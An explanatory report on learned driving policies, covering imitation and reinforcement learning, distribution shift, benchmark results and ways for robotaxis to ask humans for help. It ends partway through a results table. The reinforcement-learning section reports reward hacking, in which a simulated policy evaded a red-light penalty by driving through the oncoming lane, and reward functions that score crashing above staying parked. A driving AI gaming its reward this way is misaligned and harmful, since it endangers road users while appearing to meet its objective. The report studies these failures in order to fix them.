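# Learned driving policies in unfamiliar situations, and asking humans for help

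## What a learned driving policy is and how it can ask for help

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns what a car senses into a planned path or a control command. Engineers train it on recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation, instead of writing a rule for every situation. Such policies now drive robotaxis on public roads. They work best in the kinds of scenes their training covered. One proposal for other scenes is for the car to recognise that they are unfamiliar, slow down or stop, and ask a person what to do.

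When a police officer waves cars through a red light, a human driver goes. A network trained on ordinary driving has many examples in its training data of drivers stopping at red lights, and few or none of an officer overriding the light. It will still produce a path, because this kind of network returns an output for any input. The path may end at the stop line, so that the car blocks a junction the officer wants to clear. It may follow the car in front, which is right here but would be wrong if the officer had just raised a hand to stop traffic. If the training data included enough officers directing traffic, the path may depend on the officer's gesture.

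Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has worked for years on getting its cars to follow officers' gestures. Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019) described a company video in which a van waited at a dead signal until an officer motioned it on. Waymo (2024) announced that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars recognise officers' instructions. But in November 2026 the company filed a recall over intersections with manual traffic control. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall appears to cover the whole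 fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already finished the software update on November 6.

A police officer directing traffic is hard for a driving policy mainly because the scene can vary in so many ways. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving is not a police officer, or if the diversion leads onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) locates the weakness in perception, where automated vehicles have trouble turning a human instruction into something the rest of the system can act on.

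### How a policy learns

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is the sensor readings at one moment and aᵢ is what the expert did next. Training adjusts the network π to minimize the average of ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ) over all the pairs, where ℓ measures the distance between the network's path and the expert's.

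Because the score is averaged over all recorded moments, and most of these are uneventful, a rare manoeuvre contributes little to it, and a network can score well while performing that manoeuvre badly. This affects even ordinary red lights. In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a behaviour-cloned policy had a 7.3% rate of overshooting the stop line at red lights. Giving more weight to braking and pulling away, and training the network explicitly on the state of the light and the stop line, lowered the rate to 6.8%, but needless stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

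Reinforcement learning does not need an expert to copy. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step, such as a small bonus for progress or a large penalty for a collision. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward over a drive. This method can expose a policy to crashes and near-crashes that nobody would stage on a road, but people design both the simulator and the reward, and the policy learns whatever behavior scores well under them.

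With either method, the training distribution is the range of situations that appear in training and how often each appears. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and what the car meets in use. A situation unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), which is a matter of degree. For example, the data may include many officers at junctions but few who disappear behind a bus for two seconds.

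A driving policy can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving and measures how far its proposed path is from the one the human took. The policy's proposals don't change the next frame of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the policy directs, so the policy's actions determine what the sensors register next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay where the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Only closed-loop testing can reveal compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, making another mistake more likely.

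### The system around the policy

A learned policy may be one part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary and grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by what the system does and what remains for a person.

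At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a driver must constantly watch the road and correct the system when needed. SAE International does not count this as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 the ADS does all of the driving while it is engaged. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but must stay ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the ADS also handles its own failures. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition, and nobody on board has to respond. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

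Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. A Level 3 feature might work only on freeways in slow traffic, and a Level 4 taxi only in one mapped city. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor the limits of their domain and prevent operation outside it.

This monitoring can miss unfamiliar scenes because the operational design domain is a specification that engineers write, whereas the training distribution is a property of the data. For example, a junction in the permitted city on a dry afternoon is inside the domain even if the officer standing in it resembles nothing in the training set. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unannounced road construction within its domain and cannot find a way around it.

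### End-to-end and hybrid designs

In an end-to-end policy, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. The older alternative uses separate components to detect objects, predict how they will move, and plan a path. Some of these components may be learned and others written by hand. For example, a simple hand-written check might reject any path that crosses a stop line on red, even when an officer is waving the car through.

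The label "end-to-end" causes some confusion because engineers also use it for a way of training. A system can have several modules and still be trained end to end, as long as the error signal from the final driving decision passes back through all of them and adjusts each one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov on this point.

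Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design of this kind, built around a large model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their positions. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Smaller versions of the model, trained to reproduce the large one's behaviour, run in the vehicles. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. In 2026 Waymo added that this layer is also AI-based, though it tests paths against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Neither account specifies how much of the checker is learned.

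Waymo intends the vision-language model for scenes such as the officer's. The model supplies hints about what a scene means but does not control the car directly, because it is too slow and too imprecise about space. Its hints may also be unreliable. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) found that general-purpose models without special training failed to capture what people's gestures meant for traffic. This finding does not transfer directly to Waymo's model, because the paper tested models from early 2025 and Waymo trains its own further on driving data.

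Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as simpler. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company abandoned its modular code because value judgements in driving proved very hard to write as rules. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he contrasted Tesla's approach with that of competitors who keep perception, planning and control separate. Wayve trains a single foundation model for the entire driving task, but its published diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details about this sub-system.

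Supporters of the single network argue that simple designs have tended to win as data and computing power grow. Waymo objects that such a network is harder to verify. If each component has a known job, engineers can test it separately, for example by checking whether the encoder found every pedestrian. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called a monolithic design "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software also objected that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Each company is describing its own product favourably, and the practical gap between the designs may well be smaller than either side suggests.

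An incident on the road is evidence about the whole driving system. When a robotaxi enters a closed lane, the policy may have proposed a bad path, but the encoder may also have missed the cones, the map may have been out of date, the checking layer may have passed a path it should have rejected, or a remote worker may have given poor advice. Public documents rarely separate these possible causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator about flooded roads, identifies the component at fault only as the fifth- and sixth-generation ADS. A remedy can also leave the policy unchanged. After its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, Waymo took the fleet off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain without showing what the network would do there. A good record is also evidence about the whole system, since a checking layer or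 a remote worker may have caught the policy's errors.

### Four ways of asking

A system can put a question to a human at four different points, and the person's job differs in each.

A policy can first get help during training. It drives in simulation or under supervision, and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it got into. Engineers add these answers to the data and train the policy again. The best-known version of this procedure is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. Waymo uses a similar but automated process. A learned critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and the company generates better alternatives as new training examples. In both cases, the corrections take effect only after the policy is retrained, so no car is waiting for them.

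On the road, the system can ask a person in the car to resume driving. This take-over request, which SAE International calls a request to intervene, is part of Level 3 automation. In one of the SAE standard's examples, which resembles the opening scene, a traffic-jam feature encounters emergency responders who are sending vehicles to an exit, and it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who then drives manually. The ADS must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 2 system has no equivalent because its driver should already be supervising. A Level 4 car may invite a passenger to drive, but it must be able to stop safely if the passenger is asleep.

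In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS continues to do the driving. If a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) calls the conditions that lead to a request for assistance "triggers". These conditions can be ordinary. For example, Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the ADS can reject the advice.

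The last possibility is to hand the car to a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time and can overrule the ADS. In SAE International's example, a campus delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure and a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because it sometimes means only remote driving and sometimes includes remote assistance. The distinction matters for safety because a remote driver needs a fast, continuous connection, while a remote assistant can answer a single question about a stationary car.

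SAE International does not class the officer at the junction as an adviser or a remote driver, because it excludes people who merely create conditions that the ADS senses, such as an officer announcing that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The officer's gesture is part of the scene, and the ADS has to interpret it or ask somebody else.

### The safety argument for asking

The case for asking on the road is a chain of five premises about situations that the policy would otherwise mishandle.

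1. The system recognises that it may fail. At the junction, something in the software has to register that the red light and the waving officer are a combination the policy may get wrong.
2. It does so early enough, while there is still time to slow down, stop or alert someone, and before the car has entered the junction.
3. The car can wait safely. For a remote request this usually means standing still without endangering passengers or other traffic. For a take-over request it means driving on competently until the person has control.
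4. A person answers in time, before the scene has changed or the wait has itself become a hazard.
5. The answer is better than the policy's own choice, and the car or the person carries it out correctly.

A system's detection rate is the share of mishandled situations in which it raises an alarm or asks for help. It measures how far the first premise holds. A system can increase this rate by asking more often, but it will then also ask in scenes the policy would have managed. This lowers its coverage, which is the share of driving it handles without asking a human.

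A request works only if all five premises hold, so the probability that it works is the probability of the first premise times the probability of each later premise given the ones before it. If each premise held in 95% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about 77%. A failed premise does not always lead to a crash. A car that asks in time and gets no answer may only block the junction, which is still a problem for an ambulance behind it.

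## Why policies trained by imitation fail in unfamiliar situations

A policy trained by imitation can end up in an unfamiliar situation in two ways. First, its own errors can lead it there. If it steers slightly wrong, the car can end up half a metre from where a human would have been, and few recordings show what to do from there. Second, the car can encounter a scene that the training data lack, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, even if it has driven well up to that point. Both are distribution shifts, but they need different remedies. Engineers can find the states a policy drifts into by letting it drive, but they can add a missing scene to the data only after someone has thought of it or it has happened on the road.

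### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much drift can cost. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each bad step costs 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at a given step, measured in states the expert visits. Until the policy makes an error it is still in such states, so the chance that its first error comes at step t is at most ε. After that the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case every step from t to the end is bad, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps. Adding this up over all possible values of t gives

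ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. If J(π) is the expected total cost of a drive by the policy and J(π*) the expected cost of a drive by the expert, then J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. If the error rate is 0.0001 per step and the car never recovers from an error, the formula gives 0.0001 × 600 × 601 / 2, or about 18 bad steps on average. About 94% of drives contain no error, and in the other 6% the car is off course for about half a minute on average. If the car recovered right after each error, the average would be only 0.06 bad steps. Without recovery, doubling the drive to two minutes roughly quadruples the average number of bad steps, to about 70.

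Cost growing with T² is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that it does occur in some tasks. Driving is usually more forgiving, because human drivers wander within their lane and correct themselves, so the recordings contain some recoveries from small drifts. Later theoretical work has also found conditions under which the cost of behaviour cloning grows more slowly. Still, an error rate measured on the expert's driving is a poor guide to how a policy will perform unless one also knows how it copes after an error.

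More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once, or half a second of movement, did far better. This fits the explanation that errors compound, because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to err. But the paper also cites evidence that a policy deciding at every step can do just as well if it acts on a slightly old observation, so compounding is probably only part of the explanation.

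### Collecting data where the policy goes

DAgger, a training procedure in which an expert corrects the policy's own driving, removes the quadratic growth in error when the policy can recover from its mistakes.

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy drives, and the engineers record every state it reaches. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in states a better one would never see.
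3. For each recorded state, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The bound changes because ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, including those it reaches after a mistake. Suppose the policy drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Having the policy drive one more step adds at most u times the probability of an error at that step. Going from the expert driving every step to the policy driving every step takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most uTε, which is linear in T.

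If a good driver could undo any of the policy's errors within a second, u would be about 10 steps, and the one-minute drive would have at most 10 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.6 bad steps on average. If an error is irreversible, such as driving off a bridge, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. The value of ε may also be higher than before, since the policy now has to act well in a wider range of awkward states.

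Online learning, the theory of making repeated predictions as data arrive, explains why DAgger should find a policy with a low error rate on its own states. Each round trains the policy that does best on all the data so far. Over many rounds, the average loss of these policies, each measured on the states it visited, approaches the loss of the best single policy on the combined data. At least one of them must do at least as well as the average. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally do not have. It also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, although the experiments needed far fewer.

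In one of those experiments, Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space in the video game *Super Tux Kart*. When they trained it only on a human's laps, adding more laps did not improve it, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a second experiment, with *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there.

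### Inventing the mistakes

DAgger is hard to use with real cars because a partly trained policy has to drive while an expert labels the correct action without controlling the car. Later variants reduce the expert's work by asking for labels only in selected states. Another option is to create artificial mistakes for training instead of waiting for the policy to make them.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo to imitate about 60 days of continuous human driving, some 30 million examples. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle, and it produced a path. Pure imitation was not enough, even with this much data. On a narrow street, for example, the network would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

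The team therefore altered some of the recordings. At the midpoint of a stretch of driving, they moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the new position that ended where the original did. This gave the network examples of a car returning to its lane. Some altered paths went off the road or through other cars. The team kept these because they had added penalties to the training loss for overlapping with another object or leaving the road, and the human recordings contained no collisions to learn from. Altered examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

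One simulated test had 20 variations in which the car approached a curve off-centre and pointing slightly the wrong way. The purely imitative network never recovered, while two versions trained with altered paths and the new penalties recovered in all 20. In another test, the final version hit a parked car in 10% of runs and the other versions did so in about half, though some runs started so fast that a collision may have been unavoidable. The final version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

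The invented mistakes may not be the ones a policy actually makes. *Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to hand-designed alterations in general. DAgger avoids this problem because its training states come from the policy's own driving.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also match the expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from camera images. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light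 is on. When it drives, the light stays off because nothing has yet applied the brake, and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. The second network cannot see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

The two networks are a thought experiment, but the researchers produced the same effect in simple video games by drawing a small symbol on the screen that showed the player's previous action. In *Pong*, a policy trained with the symbol predicted held-out expert demonstrations better than one trained without it, but played worse.

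A car's past motion can mislead a driving policy in much the same way. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than the one without it. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other policy, although the results varied a lot between runs. ChauffeurNet's developers were also concerned that a network might stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, so they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. Their final network responded correctly in 20 simulated scenarios, tested with and without the stop sign.

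De Haan and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, which amounts to many policies based on different assumptions about what causes the expert's actions. They then look for the right subset by asking an expert about the states where these policies disagree most, or by letting the policies act and comparing their rewards. The method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but it requires inputs that are already separated into distinct factors, unlike raw camera images.

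Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of causal confusion that they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light stays still in almost every recorded frame, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again, even when the light has turned green.

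The NoCrash study tested driving policies trained by imitation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers recorded more than 400 hours of driving by an automated expert in one town, kept 100 hours, and trained most policies on 10 of them. They tested the policies in that town and a second one, in four familiar kinds of weather and two new ones, and at three levels of traffic. At each traffic level the car had to complete 25 trips, and a trip failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. No method handled dense traffic reliably. To counter inertia, in which a stopped car tends to stay stopped, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights instead of the speed reading.

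Adding training data could make policies worse. The inertia problem grew with the size of the training set, and in one test in the new town a policy trained on 100 hours did worse than one trained on 50. Codevilla and colleagues suspected that uneventful driving accumulates faster than examples of rare reactions. Park and Levine's robot experiments suggest that this cannot be the only reason, because they found a small but statistically significant disadvantage for larger datasets even when both datasets were random samples from the same source. Using networks four times the size did not remove the disadvantage, and Park and Levine have no settled explanation for it.

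### Why low error on recordings can mislead

An open-loop test misses compounding error. A policy that relies on a shortcut, such as braking when the brake light is on, can also score well, because the human driver in the recording has already produced the cue. The test usually scores only distance, so a path half a metre off along the lane gets the same error as one half a metre off towards a cyclist.

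Bansal and colleagues found that their purely imitative network had a smaller error on 10,000 recorded examples than their final version, although the final version drove far better. Park and Levine observed something similar with robot arms, where success kept rising long after the error on held-out demonstrations had started to grow.

In *LoRD*, Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024) trained a planner on recorded driving from Boston and Pittsburgh and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. With the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements, the planner's closed-loop score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.78 in the American cities and 0.74 in Singapore, a fairly small drop given the change in driving side.

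They then trained the planner further on Singapore data. Its average distance from the recorded human path there fell from 3.32 to 2.53 metres, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 0.74 to 0.67 in Singapore and to about 0.56 in the American cities. The researchers suspect causal confusion. The Singapore recordings have fewer vehicles, lower speeds and larger gaps, so the car's own past motion is often enough to predict what it does next, and a network can learn to ignore other traffic.

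Three changes raised the Singapore score to 0.76: rewards were added for progress and avoiding collisions, the car's past motion was hidden in some examples, and a small set of extra layers was added to the network. This is only slightly better than the score of the planner that had never seen Singapore, and the test used 80 scenarios per region. The gain was larger, from 0.71 to 0.76, when the other vehicles reacted to the car.

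The same study compared a network that chose among candidate paths following the lanes with one that produced a path directly. After further training on Singapore data, the direct network had the lower distance error, 1.47 metres against 2.53. But it also had the lower score in closed-loop driving, 0.19 against 0.67.

### Tests on scenes missing from training

Most CARLA benchmarks test policies on the same types of scenario that appear in training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes 17 new types, tested with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA scenario and the other a changed version that the policies have not trained on. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or trucks block the whole road instead of one lane. Because little else differs within a pair, the difference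 in results measures the effect of the change.

The researchers tested seven learned models. Six drive from cameras, and one of these, TransFuser++, also uses lidar. SimLingo and Orion build on large language or vision-language models. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it does not have to detect them. The researchers also extended a rule-based planner to handle the new scenarios and used it to check that the routes are passable.

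| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based planner | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average, but the drop depended heavily on what the scene required. For the four best models, Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the success rate with a score that deducts points for infractions. This combined score fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unusual, such as an animal or a stop sign covered in stickers. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when it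 had to do something rare in training, such as wait at a fully blocked road.

Many of the failures look like causal confusion, except that here a change in the scene made the cue unreliable. PlanT 2.0 went from a perfect score to zero at a construction site when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, even though it still received the exact positions of the objects. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero when they removed the main warning sign instead. These models had apparently learned to change lanes for cones or signs rather than for an obstructed lane.

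On the blocked roads, the models tended to keep following the lane. In one case, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across the road and still planned to drive into it at full speed. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there. When models did hesitate, they often had no need to. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower past changed objects that did not affect their route. A system therefore cannot rely on the policy slowing down to decide when to ask for help.

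The size of these drops does not carry over directly to robotaxis, because the researchers simulated the scenes and designed them to expose failures. One scene, a wall painted with a picture of a road, took the four best models from nearly perfect scores to zero. The tested systems are also research models, with much less driving data than a commercial fleet collects. These caveats weaken the PlanT 2.0 result less, since it shows that better sensors or object detection alone would not eliminate the drops.

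### Learning from a planner's failures

Arasteh and colleagues, at Huawei, developed a way to train a policy on its own mistakes without an expert to correct them. Their planner generates candidate paths and gives each a probability. Ordinary imitation training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the expert's path. The researchers then let the trained planner drive through 12-second segments of recorded traffic, and saved the states from every run in which it hit something, left the road, broke a traffic rule or got stuck.

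No human had driven from those states, so there was no correct path to copy. But the other vehicles were replaying a recording, so their future positions were known, and the software could check which candidate paths would have been safe and legal. Training then raised the combined probability of all the valid candidates by minimizing the loss −log Σ P(τ), where the sum runs over every valid path τ. The researchers kept mixing in expert examples so that the planner would retain what it had learned.

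On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA scenarios, success rose from 48.7% with imitation alone to 72.3%. A combination of imitation and reinforcement learning reached 60.4%, and the rule-based expert that supplied the training data reached 84.3%. Success barely changed, at 49.2%, when the new loss was used only on the expert's recordings, so the improvement came from the failure states. These figures are for planners with exact information about the scene, and a version using cameras reached 65.4%.

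The method checks each path only three seconds ahead. A path may pass the check and still leave the car trapped beside a construction site a moment later. The check also assumes that other road users will not react to the car, which is often false when the car merges or crosses a crowded junction. Arasteh and colleagues limited the second problem by keeping the recorded pieces short.

The gains are mainly evidence about drift. Bench2Drive uses types of scenario that also occur in training, so a higher score does not show that the planner would stop at a fully blocked road if it had never encountered one in training. The method can learn from such a scene only after someone has added it to the simulator or a car has recorded it.

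## Why policies trained by reinforcement fail, and whether scale fixes it

Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes. Formally, training maximizes the expected total reward

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the car drifts half a metre off its line, the drive continues from there, so the policy gains experience of the states its errors lead to. This removes much of the compounding error found in imitation. It also weakens misleading cues. A policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on will hit things in the simulator, and the collisions lower its reward.

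Policies trained by reinforcement can fail because the reward leaves out things that drivers care about, because the simulator's road users and sensors differ from real ones, or because the policy fits its training maps too closely.

### Rewards that favour the wrong action

Suppose a reward gives +1 for every 100 metres of progress, −0.1 for every second spent standing still, and −20 for a collision, which ends the drive. The car is halfway through a one-kilometre trip when it reaches a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. It can enter at once, with a 10% chance of a collision, or wait a minute until the way is clear. The expected rewards from that point on are:

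- entering at once: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5
- waiting: 5 − 60 × 0.1 = −1

Entering at once is the optimal action, so a better training algorithm would only produce it more reliably. Raising the collision penalty to 55 makes the two choices equal. But the penalty would have to be 595 if the risk of a collision were 1%, and 5,995 if it were 0.1%. Whoever picks these numbers is deciding how much collision risk to accept to avoid a minute's wait.

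Many published reward functions have this kind of flaw. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, it was possible to compare the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the crash earned more.

The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned a higher reward. In the example above, ignoring the penalty for standing still, a completed trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and a parked car earns 0. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving and parking are equal when 10p − 15(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the car crashes about once every 2 km. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards,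 driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, by the researchers' rough estimate. The rewards came from research projects from 2021 or earlier, one of them for a racing game, so they are weak evidence about the rewards that robotaxi companies use today.

A huge collision penalty may also teach a policy never to move, because the policy crashes a lot early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. Another option is to set a limit on crashes separately from the reward. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) compared this with subtracting a crash penalty from the reward, using simulated roads scattered with obstacles. They measured crashes by the number of time steps in a collision. When they subtracted this number from the reward, the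 policy completed 80% of its drives and averaged 3.4 time steps in a collision. With a separate limit, the average fell to 1.9, but the completion rate also fell, to 71%.

A policy can also earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalized it for crossing the stop line at a red light. In their simulator, the line spans only the lane entering the junction, and the policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which their simulator allowed but the test simulator did not.

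The Tartu reward also contained nothing about giving way. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. An extra penalty for driving through a junction on red should close the first loophole. Rewarding a car for giving way is harder, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for telling whether it has.

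### Simulated traffic and sensors

The Tartu cars avoided colliding with each other partly because the same policy drove all of them. This way of training, called self-play, is convenient because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, but the cars may settle on conventions that human drivers do not share.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on about 63 years of simulated driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They tested each policy in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The policy trained purely by self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of the scenes. It also drove much faster than people do, because the discount factor γ makes an early arrival worth more.

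The researchers trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then repeated the self-play with a penalty for straying from that policy's choices. This reduced the rate of at-fault collisions to 0.7% and made the remaining collisions less severe. By comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach, but a large model of human driving supplies part of the reward.

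Recorded traffic is also an imperfect substitute for real drivers, because it does not react. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained only against recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with such traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the same policy drove the other cars. A policy can therefore adapt to the particular road users in its simulator.

The same applies to the car itself. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, the test simulator, until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the training cars responded to steering and acceleration. The simulator gave the policies the exact positions of nearby objects. On a real street, walls and parked vans hide some objects, and sensors measure the positions of others inaccurately, so Sisask and colleagues plan to simulate both problems in training.

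### More training maps

A policy can also learn the layout of its training roads instead of learning to drive in general. MetaDrive is a simulator that builds road networks at random from pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. Li and colleagues used it to train policies on different numbers of maps, then tested them on maps not used in training. A policy trained on a single map did much worse on new maps than on that one. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose, crashes became rarer, and the performance gap between training maps and new maps closed.

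But training on more generated maps did not raise the policies' success rate on 100 real scenes recorded by Waymo. Replacing some of the generated training scenes with recorded ones did raise it, even when the total number of training scenes stayed at 100, so more variety helps if it is the kind the car will meet.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies on up to 50,000 recorded scenes, each with its own small map. They tested the policies on 200 held-out scenes in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths especially often. The table shows how often the policies caused a collision.

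| Training scenes | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

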